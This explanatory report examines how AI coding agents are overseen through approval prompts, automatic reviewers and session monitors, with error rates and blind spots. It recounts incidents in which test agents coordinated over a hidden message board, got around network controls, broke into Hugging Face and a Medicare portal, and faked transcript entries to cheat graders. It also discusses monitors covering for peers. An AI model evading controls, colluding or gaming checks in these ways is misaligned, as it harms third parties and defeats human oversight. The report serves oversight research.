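In one example of an uninformative prompt, a user asked the coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for approval to run a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and searched for the result. One of the answers the user could choose would also have stopped future prompts for the same editing command. A short command that starts a script, such as `python3 setup.py`, can be just as uninformative.

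Prompts can also lead people to turn off protections. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Of the incidents and attacks with known outcomes, 40% involved irreversible damage. Most affected users noticed immediately, but 10% noticed only later and 8% did not notice at all. Zhong and colleagues say the unnoticed cases typically involved theft of passwords or similar secrets and were reported by security researchers.

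These reports cannot show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a problem. People are also more likely to post about a deleted home folder than about a small mistake they quickly repaired, and they can't report a leak they never discovered. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, more than any other product, but it may have more users, or users who are more likely to complain in public.

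We can't tell from the reports how much riskier automatic approval is, because they cover 13 products over two years and the share of all those sessions that ran without prompts is unknown. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with checks bypassed, but comparing these figures doesn't show that bypassing the checks adds no danger, since the 25% covers only one product.

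Zhong and colleagues propose moving most of the user's decisions to the end of the task. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, and interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as an attempt to read a private key. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision.

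This would have helped the Cursor user, who could have rejected the deletions. It would not reverse an upload, so the system has to stop the agent before it reads the data or sends it. The user still has to spot the damage in the final list of changes, which may be long when an agent has worked for hours.

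## Automatic reviewers that decide what reaches a person

People asked to approve each of an agent's actions tend to stop reading the prompts, but waiting until the end to check the work can leave them with hundreds of changes to review. Automatic reviewers are meant to ease both problems by passing only some of the agent's actions to a person.

The reviewing model can check each action before it runs, as in Claude Code's auto mode, or read whole sessions afterwards and send a few to staff, as OpenAI does with its employees' coding agents. A check beforehand must be quick because the agent is waiting, but a later review can take account of everything the agent did.

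### How auto mode decides

Auto mode puts each action through a fixed series of checks, and the first one that applies determines the outcome. The user's rules come first and can allow an action, deny it or force a prompt. Next, Claude Code approves most file reading and most edits inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and undo those edits later. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action.

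Anthropic disables allow rules that would let an agent run any code, such as the broad Python rules many users wrote to avoid prompts. Narrow allow rules still apply, so if the invoice company's old rule covers only uploads to the debugging website, the upload of customers' addresses would run without the classifier checking it.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's commentary, which might contain a persuasive excuse, or the results of tool calls, which might contain hostile text from a web page. These omissions sometimes hide where the agent got a piece of information. If an agent deletes a job the user never named, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

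The classifier decides in up to two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer replaces the first.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data outside, running downloaded code, destroying files that existed before the session and changing live systems. By default it trusts only the project folder and the online repositories linked to that folder when the session starts. Users can authorise some dangerous actions, but the request has to be specific. Asking an agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite the repository's history. A few actions, such as sending company secrets outside, stay blocked in auto mode whatever the user says.

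One of Anthropic's own agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next. Often the user does not need to be asked, because the agent is told why the action was refused and instructed to look for a safer method without working around the block.

Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, and resumes once the user approves the blocked action. In March 2026, Anthropic stopped agents running with no user present when they reached either limit. Its current documentation says that these agents keep working, though the action stays blocked.

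### How often the classifier is wrong

In its March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic reported tests on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Number | Error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
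| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many harmful actions. The invented shift of 20,000 actions shows why Anthropic might accept this. With the quick check alone, which misses 6.6% of harmful actions, the classifier would block about 19 of the 20 harmful actions and roughly 1,700 harmless ones. With both stages, it would block about 17 harmful actions and 80 harmless ones. Precision would rise from about 1% to 17%, but three or four harmful actions would go ahead instead of one or two.

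The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses among 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. A bigger problem is that Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The test therefore left out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may well also be the hardest for a classifier to detect.

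In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says it tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. Few people seem to be that careful, since auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands in the test and human testers blocked only 13.6%.

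The error rates may have changed since March, because the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then and now usually runs on Claude Sonnet 5, with a longer list of rules. The tests also covered only coding work, and the false-alarm rate came from Anthropic's own staff. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, which will bring it to people doing other kinds of work.

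Companies that use auto mode can easily count its denials, but someone has to read them to find out how many were correct. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of session records at the software company Gusto contained a denial. She treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial even if the agent does nothing wrong.

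### A reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, and its automatic reviewer, Auto-review, checks only requests to act outside that sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as a separate Codex agent that decides on one request at a time. Unlike auto mode's classifier, it receives the results of relevant tool calls, and it can look up missing information. This gives it more evidence but also exposes it to any hostile text in those results. It does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning.

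In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review denied seven of 720 requests. The agent found another way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times, so Auto-review cut interruptions by a factor of 240.

Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can pick it from a list of up to ten recent ones and approve a single retry. The reviewer then checks the action again, with the user's approval included as context, and can still deny it. This is a useful safeguard against careless approvals.

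Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on real requests that OpenAI staff had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. Some of the other 0.9% may be correct denials, because staff may have approved requests they should have refused. On invented examples, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions resulting from prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. The 99.3% covers three kinds of attack. The figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not very serious.

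These rates can't be compared with auto mode's, because the companies used different examples. The reviewers also cover different actions. Auto-review doesn't check actions that the sandbox permits, so an agent can damage project files without review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could stay within the sandbox or make requests that look harmless.

### Tests arranged by Anthropic

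To see whether auto mode reduces harm in real use, Anthropic examined only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

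Both percentages cover only sessions that the software picked out as suspicious, so neither is a rate for ordinary sessions. Comparing them would also be misleading if the software flagged sessions differently in the two modes. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode contain serious harm, and the software flags all of them. If it also flags 937 other manual sessions, the rate for manual approval is 6.3%. If it flags 2,562 other auto-mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts look suspicious, the rate for auto mode is 2.4%, although both modes had the same number of sessions with serious harm.

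Anthropic does not report the number of sessions in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have kept manual approval on. Anthropic ran this analysis itself, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated it.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested auto mode again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

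The unseen attacks are the better test because Anthropic couldn't prepare for them. After the changes, auto mode caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had also missed 12% of these attacks before the changes, it would now miss nearly 8%. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes increased false alarms or whether it paid Apollo for the work.

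Anthropic did commission the comparison with Codex. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, using scenarios it had kept from Anthropic. The products also had versions with no automatic reviewer, which turn out to be essential for understanding the result:

| | Successful attacks without a reviewer | Successful attacks with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
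| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence for auto mode, because the attacks almost never worked on the Claude models even without it. If the average covers the same three models that Trajectory Labs tested with auto mode, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto-review faced many more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it prevented about two-thirds of them. The comparison suggests that Claude models resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it doesn't show that auto mode is the better reviewer.

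Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. A perfect score on 72 scenarios does not rule out other attacks that work. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes a different kind of attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims that it succeeds 80% of the time.

### Reading whole sessions afterwards

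In March 2026, OpenAI reported that a model was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from coding agents working for its own staff. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, reads everything the agent received and did, including its reasoning. More serious cases go to a person for review within 30 minutes.

Over five months, OpenAI's monitoring covered tens of millions of sessions and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day. Even ten million sessions would average about 67,000 a day. Reviewing each one for 233 seconds, the time participants in the Magentic-UI study took to judge one answer, would require more than 4,300 hours of work a day. One person could review the seven alerts in three and a half hours, spending half an hour on each.

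At that rate, an operator has time to open the trace, ask the employee what they wanted and work out what happened. But half an hour is too long to stop something like the invoice agent's upload.

The low number of alerts also doesn't show that little went wrong. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported on their own, as well as things they hadn't. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice. Anthropic's set of 52 actions has the same weakness.

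Google DeepMind (2026) has built a similar prototype, which reviews coding agents' sessions afterwards, sorts suspicious events by type of threat and passes its findings to people. The prototype has reviewed about a million tasks, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). Google DeepMind used the results to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, so it can respond to problems such as accidental deletions as they happen. Google DeepMind says companies must block the most dangerous actions, such as major cyberattacks, before they run.

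Both companies found that agents mostly caused problems by misunderstanding people or trying too hard to finish a task. OpenAI had not found sabotage or hidden long-term plans. These findings suggest that reviewers should concentrate on what users authorised. They are weaker evidence that agents have no hidden aims, because an agent that concealed its aims well would be the least likely to trigger an alert.

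### Mistakes that nobody sees

An operator who relies on an automatic reviewer can miss wrongly allowed actions, as can one who filters to denials. When auto mode wrongly allows an action, the operator gets no notification, and the action doesn't appear in the "Recently blocked" tab. Operators also have less reason to check what the reviewer allowed as its reputation improves.

Anthropic's best reply is that manual approval also lets harmful actions through, and its tests suggest that manual approval lets through more than auto mode does. This is a good reason to prefer auto mode to approving commands out of habit. But a user who approves a command has the chance to read it and may remember it when something breaks, while a user in auto mode may not know that the command ran.

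Another worry is that an agent and its reviewer are often similar models. By default, a Claude model reviews Claude Code and an OpenAI model reviews Codex. If the invoice agent treats an error log as harmless debugging material, a reviewer with similar training may do the same. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) used Claude models to assess reviews by Claude models, and acknowledges that language models can favour work that resembles their own.

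A reviewer might also deliberately cover for the agent. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the objection that oversight breaks down if a monitor "won't flag failures because it's protecting its peer". Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has reported finding this in practice, although the cover-up itself would make it harder to find.

Companies have partial solutions. Auto mode hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, and Codex separates the reviewer from the agent so that the reviewer isn't trying to finish the agent's task. OpenAI staff say they check sessions several times with different monitors, including older models. Different models should make somewhat different mistakes, but models from one company may still share many of them. If a company is willing to share the data, it could have another developer's model review a sample of sessions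 and compare the results.

Reading an agent's reasoning can reveal a bad plan before any action looks suspicious, but only if the reasoning remains informative. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor, which is a problem for OpenAI's session monitor because it uses that reasoning. Auto mode and Auto-review don't use the reasoning, so they would be unaffected, but they also can't catch an agent whose plan is harmful while its actions still look ordinary. Anthropic therefore regards checking actions and reading the reasoning as complementary.

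Even with these measures, it is still necessary to limit what an agent can reach. Anthropic says that any defence based on probabilities will miss something, and that it has put most of its engineering effort into containing agents. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes network rules that let the company's own agents reach expected websites, block certain others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Such an approval rule would have helped with the invoice agent's upload only if the debugging website had not already been on the expected list.

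Willison is uneasy about the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, and he doubts that a classifier can solve prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that the classifier's misses matter less. This is the most reliable protection where it is practical, but some agents, such as one that repairs invoices, need some of that access to do their work.

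### What is left for the operator

With an automatic reviewer in place, the operator no longer answers every prompt and instead handles escalations, checks samples of what the reviewer allowed and changes its rules.

Escalations should be easier to review than ordinary prompts in one respect, because harmful actions are more common among them. But they are also the cases the software couldn't settle. In Yan's experiment, people approved 46% of the unnecessary actions that a screening model had referred to them.

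Claude Code returns to manual approval after three denials in a row. If false alarms were independent and occurred 0.4% of the time, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sequences, so a run of three almost always means that the agent keeps attempting the same kind of action. Anthropic says these repeated denials usually occur because the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. An operator who learns this from experience may start approving escalations by habit, even when the classifier was right.

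Of the three tasks, only sampling can uncover what the reviewer missed. If OpenAI's staff read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions that the monitor had not flagged and found nothing wrong, the 95% confidence interval would still allow for harm in up to 0.37% of sessions, or about 250 out of 67,000 a day.

Codex keeps transcripts of Auto-review's decisions on the user's computer, and OpenAI suggests asking Codex to analyse them before changing the rules. This saves time, but it means the agent under review is advising on how strict that review should be, so a person should read at least some of the transcripts.

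Changing the rules may matter more than any other task, because one change can affect thousands of later actions. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how a company can list the websites, storage and repositories it trusts, using ordinary sentences that the classifier reads. The company can also add "hard" denial rules, which the classifier enforces whatever the user says, and "soft" ones, which the user can override with a specific request.

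A developer's personal exception can override an organisation-wide soft denial. A company that writes its own list of denials can also easily discard the built-in ones, such as the rule against running downloaded code, by leaving out a short code for the defaults. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule, which applies before the classifier and which persuasion can't override.

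Claude Code can also draft the list of trusted systems, based partly on the websites and storage the agent used in recent sessions. The user must accept or discard the whole draft, and can edit single entries only afterwards. If the invoice agent had recently uploaded logs to the debugging website, that website could appear in the draft among a dozen legitimate ones. A hurried user might accept the draft without noticing, and the website would stay on the trusted list.

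Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and some of its customers do. Vorwerck quotes a Gusto engineer who checks each tool call by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a health technology company, does not let auto mode approve messages to other people.

Although the company's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, its recommendation makes sense if people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to hundreds of routine ones. That is plausible, but the test didn't measure it. Companies can use an "ask" rule to force a prompt for such actions. Because only the first matching check applies, the prompt apparently replaces the classifier's review instead of adding to it. The person who answers the prompt may be the last check before the change goes live, and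 should see more than the raw command.

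## Incidents in which warnings did not stop the agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed related activity in May and again in June. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident gives detailed dates for these warnings but much less detail about why people responded as they did.

Most of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store. They used this store to leave each other messages and eventually to reach the internet, where they looked for ways to cheat on the test.

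### Who saw what, and when

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | Not stated |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call responders | Investigated and let the test continue |
| 5 July | The package store had failed late the previous day | Incident responders | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found |
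| 19 July | The monitoring tool detected unusual account activity | Incident responders | Began stopping the tests after about five and a half hours |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were reaching the internet. "Knew" may be too strong, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the team that saw it happen told anyone with the authority to stop the work.

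The response to the 27 June warning is harder to excuse. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that its agents were using the store both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the test, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The scan may have looked normal for a hacking test, like the benign triggers security analysts deal with all day, but this wouldn't explain why the message board didn't worry them. They also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before.

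Responders discovered the administrator access on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had made the store fail. They revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt store running early the next day. Responders had found the message board eight days earlier, but the incident response leaders did not realise that it existed or that the agents' communication mattered. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents were on the internet again.

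Smaller signs included three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls denied an agent's attempt to connect to the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. These signs could have prompted an operator watching denials to look at the rest of the session. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone saw them. The agents' messages would have been much harder to find with a denial filter, because agents posted them using access they already had for fetching packages.

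The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. According to the unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI didn't notice its agents' role until well after the threat was over. This fits OpenAI's own dates, since it linked the attack to its agents only on 20 July.

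The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin shutting them down until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents inside OpenAI's own systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Neither Axios nor OpenAI attributes this to alert fatigue. Fatigue could have affected the decision on 27 June, but staff investigated that alert, and OpenAI hasn't said how many other alerts they were handling.

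### How visible the agents' activity was

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examine the agents' records. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They focused on 7 to 13 July and did not assess how well OpenAI responded. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

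About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (HF). Many reasoned openly about what they were doing. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", which would have shown anyone who read it that something was wrong.

Agents often planned how to get past automated checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. The agents also didn't ask people for help. In a search of all the transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered reporting the others' behaviour to a human, but none reported it. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. A company therefore shouldn't count on one agent to report another.

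The activity was written down, but there was far too much for people to read. METR received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). At 250 words a minute, a person would need 100 hours to read a single transcript of two million tokens.

METR had to give most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in credits. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's attempt to submit malicious code under a harmless label without making clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so METR could not rule out that it misled the researchers.

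The contents of a trace could also have misled a person who opened it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some entries to show a different command or result from the real one. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the software they believed would grade them. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, yet METR found faked entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two may be describing different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

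OpenAI's data suggest that a reviewer with limited time should look first at agents that have been stuck for a long time. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. A company may not know beforehand which tasks are impossible, but its dashboard could put these agents at the top of the list.

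### Whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have helped

OpenAI says that its product safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. These include classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI says the classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk ExploitGym output, and METR thinks it likely that they would have blocked many of the actions in the attack. But ExploitGym asks agents to hack software, so the classifiers might also flag an agent that was only doing what the test required. Their alerts would therefore be poor evidence that an agent had gone beyond the test.

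OpenAI also ran Codex's Auto-review on some records from the incident and says it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This test is more relevant because Auto-review judges whether an action goes beyond what the user authorised. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't report how many harmless actions Auto-review would have flagged.

In another preliminary experiment, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that Codex uses. Their tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its previous level. The experiment does not show whether a person would notice the remaining attacks.

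OpenAI says that the current version of its monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had previously used this kind of monitoring mainly on its staff's coding agents, so much of its research work had less coverage. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI improved its searches after learning what to look for, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of incident.

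An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Responders had two weeks between the 27 June alert and the break-in.

### Changes to alerts and incident response

When a severe alert goes out, the system now pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. OpenAI's most important change is probably that it now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

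OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitor detects a problem. With the 30 minutes for a decision, the limit is about an hour. If responders had met that limit on 19 July, they would have paused the tests by about 13:03, before agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

Frequent false alarms could still lead staff to dismiss alerts too quickly. OpenAI could test for this by checking a sample of the dismissed alerts.

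OpenAI is also extending its reasoning monitor to all work in which a model can use tools, and adding sensors and decoys that reveal an intruder. It is building controls that stop every test of a given type at once, and software that would end a test automatically if nobody answered a page. It also plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who has the authority to stop them. These rules would address the failure in early July, when responders had found the message board but the leaders didn't know about it.

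### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent had already entered an Australian government system that June. As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked it to find information about public spending on medicines. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts in order the emails and messages that the government released to parliament, which date the access to early on 19 June in Australia (18 June UTC).

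The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The portal holds no individual patients' data.

None of the published accounts mentions an alert at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company was reviewing past incidents because of the Hugging Face break-in. The evidence was therefore already in OpenAI's records, and the company might not have found it if Hugging Face had not been attacked.

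Once OpenAI knew, it waited four more weeks to tell the Australian government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that staff had wanted to understand the facts first. He accepted that this was wrong and that OpenAI should have shared partial information sooner.

OpenAI finally sent an email on 10 September, to an inbox where members of the public report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email.

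OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day on its review of old records, which covers about 50 petabytes of data. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Few companies could afford such a search, so most would have to flag problems as they happen.

OpenAI says an alarm now goes off during training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said the alarm had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. Disclosure took 12 weeks in the Medicare case. But the alarm did not prevent the later hack, and the 48-hour figure comes only from OpenAI.

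### The data exposure at Meta

According to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal Meta agent exposed data for two hours in March 2026, but much less is known about this incident. The exposure may have lasted that long because no software flagged it, because an alert waited in a queue, or because somebody took time to understand the alert. Each cause would need a different remedy, so a company can't learn much from the duration alone.

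### Where the warnings failed

A warning can fail because nothing recorded the action, nothing flagged the record, nobody read the flag, or somebody read it and did not act.

| Failure | Closest example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing recorded | Gaps in the transcripts METR received | Keep logs where agents cannot alter them |
| Recorded but not flagged | The access to the Medicare portal | Monitor all agents, including those in tests |
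| Flagged but not read | OpenAI's email to Services Australia, for 36 hours | Send urgent warnings to a named person |
| Read but not acted on | The alert on 27 June | Set rules for when staff must stop an agent |

The May warning might also belong in the last row, depending on what the internal team did. The response on 5 July doesn't fit any row. Staff acted quickly, but they treated the problem as a flaw in the package store and gave too little attention to the agents that had exploited it.

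A better dashboard could help with unflagged records and unread alerts, but it would probably have changed little on 27 June. Responders had already found the message board and worked out which test the agents came from. They needed a clear instruction to stop the test, or a reason to think that continuing was dangerous.

### What the published cases leave out

These cases can't show how often warnings work. When an operator notices a bad action and stops the agent in time, there is usually no victim to notify and nothing for a newspaper to report. Suppose two companies each receive 100 warnings that require them to stop an agent, and one acts on 95 while the other acts on 50. If each publishes only its worst failure, they will look equally bad.

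The cases also cannot show which of the four failures is most common. If nothing recorded an action, the company may never learn about it, so such cases will rarely be published. An unread alert may also go unnoticed unless the harm becomes obvious later. A warning that staff read and dismissed is easier to find because their investigation leaves a record.

The scan on 27 June looks alarming in hindsight, but OpenAI hasn't said how many similar scans its staff investigated and correctly dismissed. If there were hundreds, the decision was more understandable than it now appears.

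The OpenAI incidents also happened during tests and training, with unusually persistent models and fewer safeguards than customers have. An operator watching one company's invoice agents sees a different mix of actions, but could easily face the same confusion over who should stop an agent.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such reports would give a fuller count of the failures, but measuring how often people catch an agent in time would also require companies to publish how many serious alerts they received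 and what staff did about each one.
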